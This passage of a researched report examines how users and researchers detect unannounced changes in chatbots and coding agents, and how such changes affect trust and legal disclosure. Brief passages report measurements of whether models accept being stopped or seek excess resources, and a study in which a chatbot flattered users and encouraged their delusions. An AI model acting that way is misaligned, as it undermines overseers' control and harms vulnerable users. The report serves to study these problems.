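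$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{p_1 - p_2}\right)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]$$

For a fall from 80 to 70 percent, this is $28^2 \times (0.16 + 0.21)$, or about 290 runs of each version. Smaller changes take far more:

| Success rate before | Success rate after | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | about 36 |
| 80% | 70% | about 290 |
| 80% | 77% | about 2,940 |
| 80% | 79% | about 25,600 |

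A user can notice a collapse in performance within a few days of ordinary work, but not a slight decline. Anthropic's length limit caused a small drop and lasted four days. A programmer who gave Claude Code ten tasks a day would have needed most of a year with each version to confirm a drop of about that size.

She can do better by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Easy tasks that both versions complete and impossible ones that both fail then add no noise. Suppose the old version alone succeeds on 13 percent of tasks and the new version alone on 3 percent. The overall success rate has still fallen by 10 points, but about 118 tasks are enough to detect the drop, instead of 290. Kaplan cites work in which such paired comparisons were several times more powerful than comparing averages.

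These figures assume that each run provides new information. Running one prompt 290 times would give a good estimate for that prompt but almost no information about the rest of her work. In Kaplan's tests, each question comes in six paraphrases, and the calculation treats the six as one question because their answers tend to be correlated.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In one, the models were told to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

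Half of the numbers were prime, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. The June version of GPT-4 labeled nearly every number composite. It had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer had shrunk from 638 characters to 4. The step-by-step instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 points in March but by only 0.1 in June. A user who had carefully tested the instruction in March would have reached a correct conclusion that no longer held in June.

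For one task, an opinion survey, the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to see how often its answers changed by chance. The two runs differed on 2.8 percent of questions for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Between March and June, 27 percent of the model's opinions changed, so chance could account for only a small part of the difference between the versions.

A change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss of ability, though many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The code results show this most clearly. In March, 52 percent of GPT-4's programs passed the tests on a coding website exactly as it wrote them, and in June only 10 percent did. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the website could not run code with those marks. Without them, 70 percent of the June programs passed, compared with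 52 percent in March.

A company whose software fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program had a real problem that summer, while someone who copied the code out of a chat window by hand got better programs than before. They could have disagreed about whether the model had declined even if both reported their experience accurately. On prime numbers, the June version lost accuracy at least partly because it didn't write out its working, and a different prompt might have brought the working back.

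### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Kaplan's instrument measures a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts being stopped or seeks more resources than a task needs. It asks the model questions, and another model classifies the answers. Before looking for changes, Kaplan ran a null test that compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should differ only by chance. On the questions about self-interest, the samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 model versions, the number expected from a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

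Most of the noise came from the models rather than the classifier, which gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time when it rescored 600 replies. Asking more questions would therefore improve the measurement more than using a better classifier. Measurements of one unmodified model also varied by up to 3 points between server set-ups, so a difference of that size may come from the server set-up rather than a change to the model.

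Kaplan then created known changes by training two small open models on varying shares of bad medical advice. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, it showed no detectable shift in self-interest until bad advice made up 90 percent of the training data. With reasoning off, it had already shifted by 30 points at 75 percent. Someone who compares two versions at only one reasoning setting could therefore miss a large change. Because the changes came from deliberate training rather than a provider's updates, the experiment shows how sensitive such a test can be but doesn't measure how often commercial models drift.

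*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) documented a change in the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest, the alias under which OpenAI offered developers the model behind ChatGPT. In mid-August 2025, the SpiralBench benchmark had tested it in 20-turn conversations with another model playing a user who drifted into delusions or conspiracy theories. Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of these conversations in early October. In August, the model's harmful behaviours, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, had outweighed helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, by about ten to one. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

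Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and nobody repeated the test within the same week to measure how much the scores vary by chance. But GPT-4o, tested in the same way, scored about the same both times. If the benchmark or the grading had changed, GPT-4o's scores should have changed too. The reversal is also very large, so the model behind the name had almost certainly changed, though the test could not show what OpenAI had done to it.

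API tests are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in the app, and vice versa. In the same study, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat app in October, although OpenAI presented the two as equivalent.

Tests of the chat apps themselves are rarer because someone has to run them by hand. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations: Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort levels. Each configuration scored 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026. Each run took place in a new temporary chat.

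Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average, and runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Most of that increase probably came from the order of the actions rather than overnight drift, because Vasilyev shuffled the list once a day and only same-day runs shared an order. A good baseline repeats everything that varies in the real comparison except the passage of time, so the same-day runs needed different orders too.

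After the first day, the answers drifted slowly. For every configuration except Mistral, runs 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than runs one day apart. Switching to another company's chatbot changed the scores more than waiting nearly a month did.

Three larger shifts stood out against this background:

| Chatbot | When | What changed in the answers | What a user could see |
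|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days in September | Comments about 16% longer, reforms rated less contested | Nothing, unless she asked for its knowledge cutoff |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Comments on actions almost three times as long, lower confidence, milder scores | A renamed option, and a missing one the next day |
| Claude Opus 5 | Five days, 15–21 September | More neutral scores and less confidence | Nothing |

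On the six unusual days, Sonnet gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. A change in a chatbot's answer about itself is evidence that something else has changed, even if the answer is false. Vasilyev used a permutation test to check whether the longer comments on those days were a coincidence. If comment length had nothing to do with the cutoff answer, comments on those six days should be about as long as on any other six. Of the 475,020 ways to pick 6 days out of 29, fewer than one in 10,000 gave a difference in comment length as large as the one observed.

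Vasilyev had to test Opus more carefully because he had picked out its five odd days by looking at the scores. Comparing those days with the rest would have been circular, since the most unusual days in any month will differ from the others even by chance. He instead split the month at 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and the episode ended. The earlier group included four ordinary days, but 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly between the two groups. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed, and Vasilyev could not determine the cause.

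### An audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

Programmers who use coding agents have an advantage over people in chat apps, because the software keeps logs of their sessions. During the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session logs, which contained 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, by the GitHub user benvanik (2026), contains a report with the same figures and a note that Claude produced the report from the user's data.

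The logs run from 30 January to 1 April. In the early weeks, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit, but after 8 March it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6 to 34 percent. The median block of thinking shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Over a week in early March, Claude Code also stopped showing the thinking to users, and the report linked this to the decline.

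The company's explanations supported some of these findings and contradicted another:

| Finding in the logs | The company's account |
|---|---|
| Much less thinking by late February | From 9 February, Opus 4.6 decided for itself how long to think |
| Still less thinking in early March | Anthropic lowered the default effort |
| The decline coincided with hidden thinking | The change hid the thinking but did not reduce it |
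| Less reading before each edit | Consistent with lower effort and, from 26 March, lost reasoning, but Anthropic confirmed no figures |
| Thinking varied with the load on the servers | Not confirmed |

Boris Cherny, replying as bcherny on Hacker News, gave the explanations for February and for the hidden thinking. He added that the saved logs also omit hidden thinking, so a model that analyses them may conclude that no thinking took place. Anthropic later traced the complaints to three other changes, which began on or after 4 March. A user who dated the decline from mid-February may have been right, but the company confirmed only that thinking worked differently from then on.

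The logs also reflect changes in the user's own work. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, this grew to five to ten or more sessions across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March, and much of the increase was deliberate, according to the report. More agents working on less familiar code could well have made more mistakes even if Claude Code had stayed the same. The number of files read per edit had also already fallen from 21.8 in the first week of the data to 6.3 in the second, before any of the changes the company named.

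Some of the most striking figures are weaker evidence of a change than they seem. The user wrote a script that stopped Claude from giving up early or blaming problems on existing code. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user had written it in response to those failures. Running it on the old logs would show how often they had happened earlier.

The evidence about server load has a similar weakness. The report found that the typical amount of thinking varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day in the later period and 2.6-fold in the earlier one, and cited this as a sign of rationing. The 8.8-fold figure depends on a single hour with 13 blocks of thinking. Without the two hours that had 50 blocks or fewer, the variation in the later period is also 2.6-fold.

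The audit was nevertheless much better evidence than an impression. It gave dates and counts that the company could check against its own records, and Cherny replied to two of its main findings, the hidden thinking and the drop in thinking by late February. It was more reliable on what had happened and when than on why.

### When a new model seems to fade

Laurenzo had two months of logs, but people who complain within days of a model's launch that it has weakened, as some did about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, have hardly any earlier use to compare with. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, from July 2023, Willison responded to similar complaints about GPT-4. He thought it more likely that people were noticing the model's flaws because the novelty had worn off.

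Novelty can mislead people even when they judge each answer fairly. Someone who becomes enthusiastic about a model after three brilliant answers on the first day was probably lucky, and the answers she gets later will be worse on average because the luck does not continue. She may also have overlooked mistakes at first that annoy her a week later.

Users also give a model harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose it succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones. In the first week, a fifth of a user's tasks are hard, and 80 percent succeed overall. Encouraged, she makes half of them hard, and her success rate falls 15 points to 65 percent, even though the model hasn't changed.

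These explanations lead to different predictions. If only the novelty has worn off, blind judges should rate the model's new answers to her first-week prompts as highly as the old ones. If her tasks have become harder, the first-week tasks should still succeed as often as before. If the model or the software around it has become worse, the old prompts should now give worse results. When a user complains without having rerun old prompts, fading novelty and harder tasks are at least as likely as a hidden change, because they affect nearly everyone who starts using a new model.

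These arguments are not a safe default, however. They would also have applied to the complaints about Claude Code in March 2026, which Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing from ordinary variation. That April, Willison wrote that those complaints had been "grounded in real problems". A company that attributes every complaint to novelty will sometimes dismiss a real fault.

### Detecting a swapped model from outside

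A task-based test can miss a change that leaves the success rate alone. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell whether two sets of answers come from the same system at all. Gao, Liang and Guestrin call this *Model Equality Testing* (2025). A tester collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference copy of the model, then compares the two collections with a measure of how similar any two texts are. If $A$ is the set from the service and $R$ the reference set, the distance between them is

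$$D = \bar{k}(A,A) + \bar{k}(R,R) - 2\,\bar{k}(A,R)$$

where $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of texts drawn from the two sets named. Suppose that texts within each set have an average similarity of 0.60, but texts from different sets average only 0.55. Then $D$ is 0.10. To find out whether chance could produce that, the tester shuffles all the answers together, divides them at random into two new sets, and calculates $D$ again, thousands of times. If almost none of the random divisions gives a distance as large as 0.10, the two sources differ.

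With about ten answers per prompt, the method could detect many kinds of alteration, including quantization. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it in 2024 to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights.

That test was possible because anyone can download Llama and run a reference copy. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a reference copy of GPT-6 or Claude, so a user can only compare today's answers with ones she saved earlier from a model of the same name. She may be able to tell that something changed, but not whether the earlier system was the one the company had advertised.

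A provider could also deliberately make a substitution much harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting subtle substitutions, such as a quantized copy, and providers that swap the model for only some requests. Suppose a provider replaces a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time with one that succeeds 70 percent of the time. By the sample-size formula, 290 runs of each are enough to notice. If the weaker model handles only one request in ten, the overall success rate falls to 79 percent, and the tester needs about 25,600 runs of each.

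Some APIs return the probability that the model gave to each token, which is far more informative than the text. Suppose the probability of a word falls from 67 to 66 percent. A tester who sees only which word the model picked would need about 35,000 answers from each version to detect this. A tester who sees the probabilities would need only a few requests, enough to average out small rounding errors on the servers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) used this idea to detect changes as small as one additional step of training. Because the method requests a single token at a time, it cost about a thousandth as much as earlier ones. But many APIs do not return these probabilities, and chat apps do not show them.

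Even a sensitive test of this kind shows only that the answers now come from a different distribution. The cause could be new weights, a revised system prompt, a different sampling setting or a repaired fault. The test also can't show whether the change matters to anyone. It would have detected a difference between GPT-4's programs from March and June 2023 because of the formatting marks alone, although more of the June programs were correct.

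## What unannounced changes do to trust

Most people never test whether a chatbot has changed. They decide how carefully to read its answers based on earlier ones, which may have come from a different model.

### Matching trust to reliability

The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the accident as a case of people trusting a machine too much. The paper defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose.

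Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much accept answers they should have checked (over-reliance), while people who trust it too little redo work it did correctly (under-reliance). Lee and See also use the term "temporal specificity" for how closely trust follows changes in a system's ability over time. Users of a chatbot that changes without notice need their trust to follow those changes closely, but they have little information to help them adjust it.

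Suppose a user has learned that a model is right 90 percent of the time when it copies figures from reports. She checks every fifth answer and catches any mistakes in those. An unannounced change lowers the model's accuracy to 70 percent, but she still checks only every fifth answer.

| Per 100 answers | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the model makes | 10 | 30 |
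| Mistakes she catches | 2 | 6 |
| Mistakes she accepts | 8 | 24 |

She now accepts 16 more mistakes per 100 answers. If $c$ is the share of answers she checks, and the success rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of extra mistakes is

$$100 \times (1-c) \times (p_1 - p_2)$$

It would be 20 if she checked nothing and 10 if she checked half.

Her spot checks could alert her to the change. She finds six mistakes in 20 checks instead of two, and at the old success rate she would find six or more only about 1 percent of the time. But she would have to keep count to notice, and by then she has accepted 24 mistakes.

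Her old habit of leaving answers unchecked was sensible. Suppose a check takes two minutes and she loses 15 minutes later for each mistake she accepts. At a 90 percent success rate, she loses an average of 1.5 minutes per unchecked answer, which is less than the check would take. At 70 percent she loses 4.5 minutes, so she should check everything. Missing a drop from 90 to 70 percent would therefore waste 2.5 minutes per answer, five times the half minute she would waste if the model improved from 70 to 90 percent and she went on checking everything.

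There is some evidence that people miss declines in an AI system's quality. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for measuring trust while a system is running, reports that drops in quality were "more often absorbed than registered". *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

### When a more accurate model leads to worse decisions

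An update that makes a model more accurate overall can also hurt users if it adds errors where they have learned to trust the model. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients.

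Suppose she sees 1,000 patients, and the old system made 50 mistakes, all about younger patients. She checked its predictions for those patients herself, so she accepted none of the mistakes. The new system makes only 20 mistakes, but if they are all about elderly patients, she accepts every one.

Bansal and colleagues tested this idea with a game in which paid online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted correct advice earned 4 cents, and one who accepted wrong advice lost 16 cents. She could also have the computer work out the right answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so accepting all its advice earned nothing on average:

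$$0.8 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 16 = 0$$

Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. The game showed them the result after every object, so they could work this out.

After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For some workers, it kept making mistakes on the same kind of object. Others got a compatible update, which introduced no new mistakes. Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares, for example. The rest got an incompatible update, which introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly.

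Compatible updates improved the workers' results. With the incompatible update, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn Marvin's weaknesses. Their results later stabilised.

Chatbot users may take longer to recover, because nobody tells them after each answer whether it was right. But they can often judge an answer by reading it, while the game kept workers from becoming experts on the objects. The experiment shows that a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions, but it is a poor guide to how large the loss would be with a chatbot.

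Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Simple prediction programs trained on 5,000 examples were better overall than earlier versions trained on 200, but often had low compatibility with them. In one test on predicting hospital deaths, the compatibility score $C$ was only 0.40. Adding a small training penalty for new mistakes often made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility could make the program less accurate.

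One penalty may not suit everyone, because users rely on a system for different things. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adjusted the training to individual users and improved this trade-off by about 20 percent on average, and by up to 300 percent for some people.

### Compatible updates for language models

Language model researchers call a new mistake of this kind a negative flip. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 85. The successor may get 8 of the original 80 wrong and 13 of the other 20 right. The negative flip rate is then 8 out of 80, or 10 percent, which equals $1 - C$. A user who mostly asks questions like those eight will reasonably say the model has become worse.

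*MUSCLE* (2024) found that in some updates the rate of negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one was wrong, exceeded 60 percent. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Adding a component trained for compatibility reduced the flips and kept most of the gains. *FlipGuard* (2024) found negative flips after training models on people's preferences, and reduced them by keeping the model closer to its earlier version where it would otherwise get worse. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that keeps the old model's predictions and chooses between them and the new model's case by case.

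People with elaborate prompts may have more to lose. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) replaced models with newer versions but kept the same prompts for judging whether documents were relevant. In nearly all model families, a prompt with a rigid, multi-step rubric produced many more new mistakes than another established prompt. The researchers suspect that a small change in one step can alter the whole judgment. The same could be true of the long templates that people share on forums, though nobody tested those.

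Software that warned users which answers an update had made worse would help. But *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs while models were answering and found none that worked in every case.

### How a ritual distorts trust

A ritual can make a user too confident in an answer. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions as before, a user loses three minutes per answer on average if she doesn't check and two if she does, so she should check. She ends her prompts with "Double-check every figure" and believes that this makes the model right 90 percent of the time. That would cut the average loss from not checking to a minute and a half, so she stops checking. If the phrase does nothing, she accepts about 20 mistakes per 100 answers and loses an extra minute per answer on average. Her belief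 does harm even if, unlike some people in the placebo experiments, she likes the answers no more than before, because it leads her to skip a useful check.

Rituals can also lead users to blame themselves for a provider's fault. Suppose a user checks every fifth answer from a model that is right 90 percent of the time, and a hidden fault lowers that rate to 70 percent. If she concludes that the model has become worse, she will check more of its answers. If she decides instead that she worded her requests badly, she can go on believing that the model is right 90 percent of the time for people who ask properly. She then rewrites her prompts but checks no more answers than before. She loses confidence in her own skill and still trusts the model too much.

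She also has no reason to report the fault, although users' reports helped Anthropic find the Claude Code faults. When the provider fixes it, she may credit her latest wording, which will make her even more likely to blame her wording next time.

The Copilot interviews showed that people often blame their prompts for disappointing answers, but those participants were not dealing with a known fault. How often users blame themselves for real faults is unknown. Users can also blame the model for a problem in their prompt, as did the blogger who lost faith in Claude 4 models because of an old system prompt written for ChatGPT.

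People find it hard to tell whether a model has changed, even when asked to look for a change. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people run eight searches for matches to Civil War portraits, each with one of two face-recognition models chosen at random. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 48.9 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

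Participants reported a change 57 percent of the time when the model had changed and 62 percent of the time when it had not, so their reports were no evidence of a change. Yet the old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and the screen showed these counts side by side. Participants relied instead on how accurate the results seemed, which also depended on the portrait, which usually changed between searches. Chatbot users have the same difficulty when their tasks vary from day to day.

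### Too little explanation and too much

Providers could simply tell users more, but more information does not always increase trust. In 2016, Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people in an online course who had written an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from other students. An algorithm adjusted those grades for harsh or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly gave each person one of three levels of explanation with the final grade, then measured trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6:

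| What the student saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, trust was highest when they knew how the process worked but had not seen the individual grades. Explanation had no significant effect on trust among students who got roughly what they expected. Kizilcec suggests that the individual grades may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result. The disappointed students were only part of a small sample, so the exact averages are uncertain.

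The study measured how much people trusted the grades, but not how much trust the grades deserved. An explanation that makes disappointed users trust a faulty chatbot again would not help them. *CRiDiT* gives a small example. When people already trusted the system too much, explanations that added context raised their trust in three of four cases, and in only one brought it closer to what the system deserved.

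Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that when an update changed an AI model's explanations, people's stated trust and satisfaction could change, but they were no more or less likely to follow the model's recommendations. A survey after an update may therefore be a poor way to learn whether users have changed how they check the model's output.

Users who are told only that a model is new may still make up folk theories about what changed. Mohanty and colleagues also asked ten regular users of a photo-identification website to compare its old model with one described only as a "new model". Seven preferred the new one, but their explanations conflicted. Some thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time, and one came to believe that the new model read words written on the photographs.

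Solomon and colleagues cite *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) as evidence that merely telling people a model has been updated can help restore trust after failures. Restored trust is useful if the update fixed the problem, but people may trust the system again even if it did not.

Showing people what has changed may work better. Solomon and colleagues had participants correct a simple game-playing program over five rounds as it collected coloured balls on a grid and tried to avoid lava. After each round, the researchers replaced the program with a version that fitted the corrections more closely but could play better or worse overall. Some participants got only a text notice. Others watched the old and new versions side by side on the same board as before, on a random board, or on the board where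 the two versions' scores differed most.

Participants tended to assume their corrections had helped, even though the researchers had warned them that updates could make the program worse. Seeing the board with the largest difference made them significantly better at recognising good and bad updates. A chatbot provider could similarly show old and new answers to the same prompt, choosing prompts where the difference matters. It would have to include some where the new answer is worse, which it might be reluctant to do for marketing reasons.

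### A display of shifts within one conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can also shift during a conversation while the model stays the same, because each new message changes the text it responds to. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display that showed people these shifts. They measured six traits, such as empathy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), from the activations (internal numerical values) of a small Llama model.

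For each trait, they recorded the model's internal activity while it showed the trait and while it showed the opposite. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction, $v$. Before each reply, the software took the model's current activity, $a$, and calculated how far it pointed in that direction:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

In the experiment, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations, one with an ordinary assistant and one with a role-playing character. They rated the six traits before and after each conversation. Nobody saw a chart during the first conversation. During the second, 81 people saw no chart, 85 saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message and recorded how each trait had changed.

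The researchers compared people's ratings with the model's internal scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first conversation, the typical error was about 0.6 to 0.7, and it was larger after people had talked to the chatbot than before. In the second, people with either display made smaller errors than those without one, and people with the changing display made smaller errors than those with the fixed one. Both differences were modest, about a third of a standard deviation.

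People who never saw a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and trusted it 0.27 points more, but their ratings were no more accurate. People who saw a display did not become more confident. Ordinary use of a chatbot can evidently increase trust without improving calibration.

It is less clear whether the displays helped people judge the chatbot's actual behaviour. The researchers marked people's ratings against the same kind of internal scores that the displays showed, so people could do better partly by copying what they saw. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine many readings into an overall judgment. But one participant ignored the changing display, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, while its average internal score was −0.38. The researchers count this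 as a large error, but the replies, which are what a user receives, did read as supportive.

The same model answered throughout the experiment, so it is not evidence about model updates. The measurements also apply only to that version of Llama, so a provider that replaced the model would have to build and check them again. The sorting game, the face-recognition searches and the grid program are better evidence about updates, though none of them involved a chatbot.

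### Update notices and prompt rituals

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, measured whether an update notice leads people to drop or retest a prompt ritual. A notice could get users to retry their requests without the old phrases. It could also get them to look for new ones, since the photo-website users responded to the words "new model" with new theories.

A provider could test whether update notices change how people prompt by showing a notice to a random half of its users when it updates a model, then counting how often each group uses common phrases before and after. Anthropic had a good opportunity to do this in January 2026, when Claude Code began telling people that "ultrathink" no longer did anything. But that notice named the word, and most update notices don't mention the phrases users believe in. A useful experiment would therefore compare a general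 notice with one that advises people to try their usual prompts with and without their favourite phrases.

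## What providers must disclose and what they do disclose

Most update notices in chatbots are voluntary. As of December 2026, the EU and California both regulate advanced AI models, but their AI laws concern catastrophic risks or require companies to disclose changes mainly to regulators and business customers. An EU consumer directive that predates ChatGPT comes closest to protecting someone who uses a chatbot to write job letters.

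The table shows how each set of rules would probably treat two changes that Claude Code users encountered in spring 2026: a new instruction in the system prompt and a lower default effort level.

| Rules | Who learns of a change | What counts as a change | New system prompt? | Lower default effort? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Business customers, and regulators who ask | Anything that makes the model's documentation out of date | Probably not | Probably not |
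| EU Code of Practice, most advanced models | The EU's AI Office | Anything that materially weakens the case that the model's risks are acceptable | Only if it affects those risks | Almost certainly not |
| EU Directive 2019/770, Article 19 | The consumer | A change beyond what keeps the service up to the contract's standard | Possibly | Possibly |
| California's SB 53 | Everyone | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Rarely | Rarely |

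### The EU's rules for AI models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

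The main duties are in Article 53, and their current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Each provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the Commission's AI Office or to national authorities. It must also maintain separate information for companies that build the model into their own products. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training.

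The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that business customers must receive. The list includes the release date, the licence and the maximum length of inputs, but not the system prompt, the default effort or a record of changes. The information must also give customers a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, so providers might still have to disclose a large enough change to the API.

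In its guidelines, the European Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, even after the model goes on sale. If a user suspects that a company has replaced a model with a quantized copy, the two may therefore legally be the same model. The provider would have to keep its existing documentation up to date but would not have to create a new set. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

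Much of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply. Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories update their documentation when relevant facts change, including for new model versions, and keep the old documentation for ten years after the model's launch. A business customer who needs more information to understand the model's limits can ask for it and should normally get it within 14 days. A company whose product suddenly behaves differently therefore has a right to ask why, but its users do not. The Code only encourages signatories to consider making the documentation public.

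Signatories can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has spaces for the names of a model's public versions and the date of the last update, but none for a system prompt or default effort. It also has a space for evidence, if available, that the model is authentic. The form's example for an online service is the web address that receives requests, which does not identify the snapshot that answers them.

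The Code's rules for the most advanced models, which its drafters assumed would cover about 5 to 15 companies, do mention system prompts. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that includes "the system prompt", but one model can have several. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that a company must supply the prompts for all of its own products that use the model, because an important instruction may be in one prompt and missing from another. For example, Grok 4's chat prompt included instructions for handling slanted political questions, but its API prompt did not. Chan's reading makes sense, but the text is ambiguous and the AI Office may read it differently.

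A new system prompt does not necessarily require a new report. The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. If this is because of a change the company made deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Claude Code's length limit lasted four days, so it could have been added and removed between two reports.

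The Code focuses on models that become more dangerous, so its examples of a material change include an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer. The March 2026 change that made Claude Code feel less intelligent lowered the default effort, which reduces that computing power, so it almost certainly would not have required an update.

The Code's incident reports also would not normally cover ordinary quality problems, such as a fault that only makes a chatbot lose track of earlier messages. They cover events such as deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches and major disruption to infrastructure.

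### EU consumer law

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers consumer contracts for digital services provided over a period of time, such as monthly subscriptions. The company may change the service beyond what is necessary to keep it up to the contract's standard only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company informs her clearly.

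If the change harms her use of the service in more than a minor way, she can cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The company must tell her about this a reasonable time in advance on a durable medium, such as an email she can keep. It does not have to offer cancellation if she can keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the contract's standard.

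Suppose a chatbot company adds "be brief" to its system prompt, and the letters the chatbot writes for a subscriber lose half their detail. She could reasonably argue that the company should have told her. The company could reply that the harm was minor because she can ask for a longer letter. Article 19 does not mention system prompts or model versions, so a court would have to decide.

If a company lowers the default effort but lets users choose the old setting again, as in Claude Code, the company would still have to inform them clearly, but they would probably have no right to cancel. A programmer who uses Claude Code for work may have no claim, because the Directive covers contracts between traders and consumers.

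The European Union wanted to fully harmonise the rules on modifying digital services, so consumers should have much the same rights in every member state. These are the only rules in the table that depend on how a change affects the user.

### California's SB 53

The main disclosure duties of California's SB 53 are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. According to the National Law Review, the duties are in force and apply to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, a thousand times the EU's basic threshold.

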